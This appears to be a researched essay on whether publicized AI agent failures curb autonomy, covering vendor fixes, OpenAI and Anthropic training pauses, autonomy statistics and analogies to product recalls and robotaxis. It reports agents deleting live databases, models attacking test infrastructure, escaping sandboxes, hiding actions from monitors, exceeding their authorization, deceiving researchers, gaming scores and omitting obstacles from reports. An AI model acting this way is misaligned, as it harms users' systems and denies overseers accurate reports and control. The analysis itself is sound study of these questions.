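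Railway responded similarly, using the post that explained the deletion, *Your AI wants to nuke your database* (2026), to promote new ways for agents to use its platform. One was a connection for outside agents that uses short-lived tokens with limited permissions, so no powerful password is stored on a disk. Another was Railway's own agent, which prepares destructive operations for review before they take effect. This review reduces autonomy, but only for the few actions most likely to cause a disaster. Railway has a commercial reason to prefer this approach because it sells hosting, and agents that build more software need more hosting.

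Cursor announced nothing comparable in the days after the deletion. It may still have changed its product, since software companies often release updates without explaining them. But a buyer who had read about PocketOS had little information for judging whether Cursor's agent was now safer.

### The training pauses and the shelved model

Model developers took much more expensive steps in 2026, and these are the strongest evidence that publicized failures can hold back autonomous AI. Most of the steps concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. During RL, agents run commands on the developer's own computers, often before their safety training is finished.

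| What the company stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models for release | Two weeks, after the Hugging Face break-in | Resumed with stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI: parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks | GPT-6 Astra's release began on 3 September |
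| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Less than five weeks, from about 30 July | Resumed under new rules |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Most had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

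These pauses are expensive, which suggests that OpenAI wanted more than better headlines. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

However, almost all of this work resumed within weeks, and less than two months after the break-in OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it argued was safer. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test based on the break-in, in which agents faced very hard hacking problems and could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when it ran without the safeguards that customers get, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and a model that does well on a test based on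 the last incident can still fail in a new way.

Astra's customers lost a little autonomy. OpenAI added a monitor that watches for unauthorized actions and can halt a task. In ChatGPT or the coding product Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues, while a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks, and planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The monitor therefore restricts long, unsupervised work, but OpenAI treats much of that restriction as a problem to fix.

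The September pause led to a lasting restriction on agents in training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using an "offline world" of stored web pages. It also notes that many of these models will power agents, such as OpenAI's Dots, that browse and use apps for customers. OpenAI has narrowed permissions in training so that it can keep building agents with broad permissions for customers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) stresses that the company's research settings differ from those in which customers use its models.

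Outsiders can't yet confirm how well the new containment works. Teams of agents that OpenAI used to attack it escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet before OpenAI repaired the flaws, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026). METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a separate review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

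GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding a more autonomous product. OpenAI expected it to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). In internal tests, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done.

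OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so with GPT-6.2 as the replacement, customers got a new Astra model only two and a half to seven weeks later than planned. It is unclear how far GPT-6.2 solved the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which rates the new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This failure to tell users what happened is similar to one of the two faults that OpenAI gave as its reason for holding back GPT-6.1. However, the documentation compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, which was already on sale, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than the model OpenAI shelved.

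### Reputation and the other reasons to pause

OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the break-in had underlined their urgency, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company also said it introduced them because Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help.

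The slowdown of Astra supports OpenAI's account. Astra had no part in the break-in, and OpenAI's safety framework, which dates from 2023, required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But OpenAI wrote the framework and decides when a model meets its thresholds, so it might apply the same rules more strictly after a public break-in.

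OpenAI may have paused some training in September before its agents' behaviour drew bad press. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported for the Associated Press that the decision came just hours after OpenAI disclosed its agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites. That disclosure was on Friday 25 September, but OpenAI later said that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. If that date is right, OpenAI first stopped at least some training because a research model had got onto the internet through a configuration error, and it may have stopped the rest only after the disclosure.

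Anthropic's record shows that a developer will sometimes interrupt its work without a public scandal about its models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had learned to game its scoring. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. All of this happened months before Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic chose what to include in this account and published it while under criticism, but work on this scale would be hard to invent.

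Legal exposure gives vendors another motive for caution, because anyone whose systems an agent has entered can sue or call the police, even without press coverage. The Straits Times reported that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Each of them is a possible claimant. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A planned listing raises the cost of both a scandal and a delayed product, so it doesn't clearly favour caution.

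Publicity influenced Anthropic in one way unrelated to customers. The company writes that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its July investigation, which found the three break-ins that Anthropic then made public. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection in the tests involved. Researchers learned from the Hugging Face break-in that their own agents might be doing the same thing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying the break-in started a broader change in thinking at AI companies.

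This makes publicity important even if no buyer reacts to it. But it pushes developers in a different direction from reputational feedback. A developer that fears losing customers has to satisfy them, and many customers want autonomy, whereas one that learns about a weakness in its test systems repairs it. Anthropic's repairs included a program that blocks attempts to escape from a test and stricter rules for outside testers. It said these rules don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, so the agents on sale kept their autonomy.

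Developers also have a reason for caution that repairing their test systems would not remove. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without breaking the rules.

The motives are hardest to separate for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved before any customer had used it. OpenAI was reacting to its own tests, not to lost sales. But after the summer of 2026, a break-in by a newly released model would have drawn much more coverage than a year earlier. OpenAI would have shelved the model whether it wanted to avoid harming people or to avoid headlines.

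### How much autonomy users grant

The most direct test of whether mishaps reduce autonomy is how much autonomy users give their agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures this in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

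Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This gave the agent more autonomy, but still under supervision.

Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from cautious users leaving. Suppose 100 people start using an agent and 20 of them approve everything automatically. If 50 of the cautious users later quit, 20 of the remaining 50, or 40%, approve everything automatically, although nobody has changed a setting. The figures for experienced users would also leave out people who quit after a bad failure. Anthropic describes the gradual rise as a steady build-up of trust, which is plausible, but it would need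 to follow the same people over time to show this.

Turn length is a second measure of autonomy. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic thinks users were also becoming more willing to let the agent work. But a long turn can also mean a harder task or a slower model.

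Anthropic reports a similar trend among its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic's staff are not typical users, but they had probably heard about more of the product's failures than most customers had.

Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, and only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. This fits the argument that buyers grant autonomy where they can undo mistakes. The support is weak, though, because Anthropic had a Claude model classify the actions, and the model didn't always have the context behind them.

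None of these measurements shows how users reacted to a famous mishap. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, two months after the SaaStr deletion, and Anthropic published them two months before the PocketOS deletion. Its staff figures also begin just after the SaaStr deletion. The measurements do make it unlikely that the SaaStr story caused a lasting retreat among people who went on to use Claude Code, but those people had chosen to use an agent after the story came out.

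A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev described how Claude Code had deleted his company's live database. The study reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, the share of projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. So adoption grew over a period that included a publicized Claude Code failure, though adoption isn't the same as autonomy.

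Even continuous usage data from before and after a publicized failure could be misread. The longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, as the number of users doubled within about a month. Anthropic thinks much of the drop is probably explained by the new users and by people returning from holiday projects to more limited work tasks. If an agent's deletion of data had made news at the same time, people could easily have blamed the drop on that. An influx of new users can change an average considerably. Suppose half of all sessions come from new users, who approve automatically 20% of the time, and half from experienced users, who do so 40% of the time. The average is 30%. If new users grow to three-quarters of sessions, the average falls to 25% without anyone becoming more cautious.

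A fair test would follow people who were already using an agent before the news and compare their settings in the weeks before and after it. Vendors already have the records to do this. With 10,000 users in each week, 40% of them on automatic approval, chance would typically move the difference between two weeks by about 0.7 percentage points, so a fall of 2 points would stand out. Following the same users would reduce the chance variation further. The test would also include users of a rival's agent, to show whether people became more careful with agents in general or only with the one that failed.

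## How long the damage lasts compared with how fast products change

A publicized failure may make buyers more careful for a while, and the vendor's losses depend on how long that lasts. A convenient measure is the half-life $h$, the time it takes for the rate of lost sales to fall by half. If a failure initially costs a vendor \$10 million a year in sales and the half-life is one month, the rate falls to \$5 million a year after one month and \$2.5 million after two.

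If the loss keeps fading in this way, the total equals what the vendor would lose at the initial rate over a period of

$$D = \frac{h}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,h$$

$D$ in the earlier penalty formula measures how long the damage lasts. If the damage has a half-life of one month, $D$ is about 0.12 years and the mishap costs about \$1.2 million in total. With a half-life of two years, $D$ is about 2.9 years and the total is about \$28.9 million.

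The earlier example set $D$ at half a year, or a half-life of about four months, and gave an expected penalty of \$625,000 a year against \$20 million in added revenue. Even a half-life of two years would raise the penalty only to \$3.6 million, so that vendor would still have reason to offer more autonomy. The half-life matters more when deciding whether to buy safeguards. Backups that cost \$200,000 and halve the number of serious mishaps pay for themselves only if the half-life is longer than about 2.7 months.

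Real losses may not fade completely, because some customers may never return. Even a small group of them can account for most of the total loss. If a tenth of the initial loss is permanent and the rest has a half-life of one month, the vendor loses \$6.1 million over five years, and \$5 million of that comes from the permanent tenth.

### Recovery after a contaminated product

Share prices after cyberattacks are weak evidence about $h$, because one study found a rebound within about ten days and another found no rebound. Marketing researchers have measured recovery more directly, using sales after product-harm crises, which are widely reported cases of a product found to be defective or dangerous.

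Van Heerde, Helsen and Dekimpe (2007), in *The Impact of a Product-Harm Crisis on Marketing Effectiveness*, studied one such crisis in Australia. In June 1996, health authorities linked more than 100 cases of salmonella poisoning to peanut butter made by Kraft. The contaminated peanuts had gone into Eta, the company's smaller brand. Kraft also recalled its main brand as a precaution, although that brand used different raw materials. Both were off the shelves for 21 weeks.

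The researchers had weekly data on sales, prices and advertising for Eta, Kraft and their main rival, Sanitarium, from April 1995 to December 1999. The sales data came from one supermarket chain in New South Wales. The researchers forecast what the two recalled brands would have earned without the crisis and compared this with actual revenue.

| | Eta | Kraft |
|---|---|---|
| Sales volume in the first four weeks back, against the last four before the recall | −59% | −29% |
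| Revenue against forecast, second half of 1996 (mostly off the shelves) | −90% | −84% |
| Revenue against forecast, first half of 1997 | −7% | −6% |
| Revenue against forecast, second half of 1997 | +2% | −2% |

If the losses faded exponentially once the brands returned, these figures imply that they halved roughly every four weeks for Eta and every six for Kraft. The estimate is crude because it mixes sales volume with revenue. Eta may also have recovered less fully than the forecast suggests. Over the three years after the crisis, it sold 19% less per week than before, while Kraft sold 10% more.

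Sanitarium advertised that its peanut butter was safe, and its sales tripled while the other two brands, Eta and Kraft, were missing. The increase replaced only about 28% of what Eta and Kraft had been selling at the chain, so most of their customers apparently went without or bought something the data didn't cover. Average sales suggest that Sanitarium kept part of its gain, selling 2,612 kilograms a week after the crisis against 1,780 before, although Van Heerde and colleagues, who reported those averages, interpret its later sales as a return to the old level. Combined sales of the three brands ended up 9% above their earlier average, so shoppers did not give up peanut butter for long.

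Advertising worked less well after the crisis, even as sales recovered. Before the crisis, a permanent 10% increase in Eta's advertising would have raised its sales by about 3.2% in the long run. Afterwards, it would have raised them by about 0.6%, too small an effect to distinguish from zero. For Kraft, the effect fell from 3.4% to 2.4%, although nothing had been wrong with the brand. Van Heerde and colleagues calculate that Eta would have needed to spend about A\$374,000 a week to win back its lost sales through advertising alone, compared with A\$70,000 if its advertising had still worked as before. Eta spent an average of about A\$3,400 a week on advertising before the crisis.

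An agent vendor might likewise regain its sales and still find buyers slower to believe its claims about its next product. The peanut butter study can't show how long such distrust lasts, because its model assumes that advertising's effectiveness settles at a new level once the crisis ends.

The peanut butter case is a single crisis with no comparison group, and peanut butter is very different from an AI agent. Shoppers choose peanut butter every few weeks and risk little money on a jar, while a company may choose an agent once a year and then connect it to its most important systems. The same amount of distrust could therefore last much longer among companies.

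The type of crisis may also affect recovery. *Rising from the ashes* (Cleeren, van Heerde and Dekimpe, 2013) examined whether the effects of advertising and price changes after a crisis depend on the amount of bad publicity and on whether the brand had to accept blame publicly. Agent vendors differ in how they respond to blame. Replit's chief executive called the SaaStr deletion unacceptable, while Railway and its customer argued over who had caused the loss at PocketOS.

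*Brand crises in the digital age* (Hansen, Kupfer and Hennig-Thurau, 2018), a study of sudden waves of online criticism, treats harm to a brand's image and consumers' long-term memory of the criticism as separate outcomes. The distinction is useful here because people can remember a mishap long after it has stopped affecting sales.

### Cruise, Waymo and driverless cars

Robotaxis, driverless cars hailed with an app, offer the closest case of a publicized autonomy failure with a lasting result. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a car operated by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, then dragged her, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, and Cruise paused its ride service. Cruise later agreed to pay a \$500,000 fine for lying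 about the dragging, according to a headline in Associated Press' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024).

GM executives said for more than a year that the company's Cruise robotaxis would soon be back, Mathews (2024) reported for Fortune. On 10 December 2024, GM stopped funding them. GM (2024) cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and expected to save more than \$1 billion a year. RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024) quotes chief executive Mary Barra telling analysts that deploying and running robotaxis took "quite a bit of capital".

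The regulator took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads before anyone could measure whether passengers would have stayed away, and Cruise's owner, GM, then closed the business. A loss of riders did not cause the closure, but the collision contributed to it. Cruise lost more than a year in which its competitors could expand, and GM named competition as a reason for leaving. Cruise was also losing money, however, so GM might have closed it eventually without the collision. Cruise's false account makes the effect of the collision even harder to isolate, because Cruise might have kept its permit or got it back sooner if it had told the regulator everything.

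In the short run, GM shifted its money to less autonomous systems that assist a driver, such as Super Cruise, which lets people take their hands off the wheel. GM described this as a path to fully autonomous personal cars, so it kept its long-term goal while changing its approach and timetable.

After GM retreated from robotaxis, demand grew for Waymo, an equally autonomous rival with a better reputation, much as Internet Explorer's users had moved to a browser with more features. Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, as Cruise's did. The company, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, tripled its yearly volume to 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 American cities by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026).

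Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers on the same routes, but this is the company's own comparison. Investors are also paying for much of Waymo's growth. *Waymo’s backers valued it at \$126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost \$2.05 billion on revenue of \$372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Ride numbers might look different if fares had to cover the full cost.

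### Waymo's own mishaps in 2026

Waymo then had a series of publicized failures, and California publishes enough data to show how the number of Waymo rides changed. On 19 May 2026, a passenger posted a video of his Waymo speeding through a freeway construction zone. He wrote that the cars were "not ready for highways", according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). Two days later Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, without citing a specific incident. It recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways at the end of July.

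Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, tracks the company's rides in California.

| Period in 2026 | Freeway service | Rides per week |
|---|---|---|
| April | Open | 330,400 |
| June | Paused | About 315,000 |
| July and August | Paused, then returning gradually | About 288,000 |
| September | Returning | About 357,000 |

Rides fell by about 13% from April to the summer, then reached a record. Passengers' fear may have contributed to the fall, but the missing freeway service is a simpler explanation, and Hubbard points out that the timing fits. Any effect of fear on total rides had disappeared by September.

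As with Replit's revenue, growth could be hiding lost demand. Waymo's fleet was expanding, and California had approved a much larger service area in August. The share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1% to 47.9% between the second and third quarters. That might mean demand hadn't kept up with the number of cars, although Hubbard also suggests that Waymo may have been preparing for new areas and positioning cars less efficiently while freeway service was returning.

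The freeway problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides nationwide the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press). The regulator spoke of an "imminent hazard" and referred to similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo said the recent construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

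Passengers had come back in record numbers by September, but the regulator still counted the May incidents against Waymo six months later. A regulator keeps records and can make a company prove that it has fixed a fault, so an incident can still affect its decisions after customers have forgotten about it.

The ban was also better targeted than most penalties buyers impose. It applied only to driverless operation on freeways, where the cars had failed. Waymo continued to run driverless cars on city streets and to test on freeways with people behind the wheel. Coding agents have no equivalent of a driving permit, so the vendor or each buyer would have to impose a similar restriction.

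### New versions and old news

Vendors can often restrict a product within hours of a failure, but improving its decisions takes longer. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected a flooded road and drove on at reduced speed. The same day, Waymo added restrictions on driving in conditions where fast roads might flood, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. A month later, it was still working on a permanent fix. Replit and Railway also changed their products within days of the deletions, mostly by limiting what an agent could reach or making its mistakes reversible.

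New AI models also arrive quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that the best model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, even though it had scrapped the version in between.

Large companies may take months to buy software. If a purchase takes six months, the leading model changes three or four times before the buyer signs. Suppose the buyer started looking for an agent just after a widely publicized failure. If its initial reaction to the failure has a half-life of one month, about 1.6% of that reaction is left when it signs, compared with 84% if the half-life is two years.

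Yearly contracts also make the effect harder to see. Suppose a vendor has \$100 million in yearly revenue, and a mishap at first turns away 10% of the customers who are making a decision, a share that then halves every month. If every customer could leave at any time, revenue would quickly fall by 10% and then recover. If the contracts come up for renewal evenly through the year, the shortfall builds up slowly to about 1.2%. The vendor loses the same total revenue either way, because each lost contract takes away a full year of revenue, but a 1.2% shortfall would be invisible in the sales of a company growing as fast as Replit.

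A new version also lets the vendor tell worried buyers that the product that failed no longer exists. Buyers have good reason to accept this when the vendor has fixed a specific fault and they can check the fix. After Railway's change, for example, a customer could delete a test volume through the API and see whether it was recoverable.

The answer is much less convincing when the failure came from the system's judgment. Waymo's November incidents came about three months after it returned to freeways, and after both the June recall and later software work, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). A new AI model can similarly keep an old fault or acquire a new one. To find out, a buyer has to test it in situations like the one that caused the failure.

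Ordinary use may not show a buyer whether a new version is safer before the next one is released. Suppose the old version caused serious damage in 1 task out of 1,000. A buyer would need about 3,000 tasks without damage to rule out, with 95% confidence, that the new version is just as bad ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$). At 50 tasks a day, that takes 60 days, longer than the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead. A vendor whose customers run a million tasks a day could observe 3,000 tasks in about four minutes. It could therefore tell buyers much more than they could learn themselves, provided it can detect the damage and is willing to report it.

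Rapid releases make an agent's past record, good or bad, weaker evidence about the current version. Buyers who accept that a new version makes an old failure irrelevant should also give less weight to an old version's clean record. A company that stopped requiring approval for an agent's actions after a year without trouble has much less evidence about the version its vendor shipped last week.

### When mishaps add up

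Even a short memory can produce a lasting loss if another mishap happens before buyers forget the previous one. If mishaps come at regular intervals of $T$ years and their effects simply add up, the average loss is

$$\text{average loss per year} = \text{initial yearly loss} \times \frac{D}{T}$$

If a failure initially causes a loss of \$10 million a year and that loss halves every month, one failure a year causes an average loss of \$1.2 million a year. One failure a month raises the average to \$14.4 million, more than the initial loss from a single failure. Frequent failures could therefore hold back demand even though no single one would do so for long.

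Failures at different vendors add up only if buyers count them against agents in general. If twelve vendors each have one failure a year, the industry has about one a month, but a buyer who blames each vendor separately would count only one a year against each. There is evidence that people generalize from one algorithm's failure to others, so agent failures probably add up to some extent, though nobody has measured this for agents.

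Each story may also have less effect than the one before, as buyers come to expect such failures. But a repeated failure can have more effect if it shows that an earlier fix didn't work. California's regulator cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones as the reason for its ban, so the earlier incidents made the later ones more damaging to Waymo.

If agents fail at a constant rate and more companies use them, mishaps become more frequent and $T$ gets shorter, which might strengthen reputational feedback. Safer products would counteract this, and so would editors no longer treating incidents such as a deleted database as news.

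### Failures that nobody can reverse

Reputational feedback comes after a failure. About a week after the deletion at PocketOS, Railway made such deletions reversible. The change protects other customers, but it would have come too late for PocketOS if disaster backups had not already existed.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each month of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster within a year is then about 11%. If publicity after the first disaster cut the monthly risk to 0.1%, a second would be much less likely, but the chance of the first would still have been about 11%. This limits the protection publicity can provide, which is a serious problem when the first disaster is large enough to harm people far beyond the vendor's customers.

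A vendor that expects to lose customers after a failure may take precautions, but it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a vendor is worth \$1 billion, its agent has a 2% chance of causing \$50 billion of harm, and a precaution costing \$30 million would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by \$500 million but the vendor's own expected loss by at most \$10 million, so a vendor that cared only about its own losses would skip it. A longer half-life would not change this, because the vendor already loses everything in this calculation.

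Small failures can give useful warning of a larger one if they have the same cause. The signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on before the Hugging Face break-in could have been such a warning, but outsiders didn't know about them and so couldn't respond. An agent that behaves well in ordinary work but fails when it first gets access to something critical might not produce any small failures to learn from.
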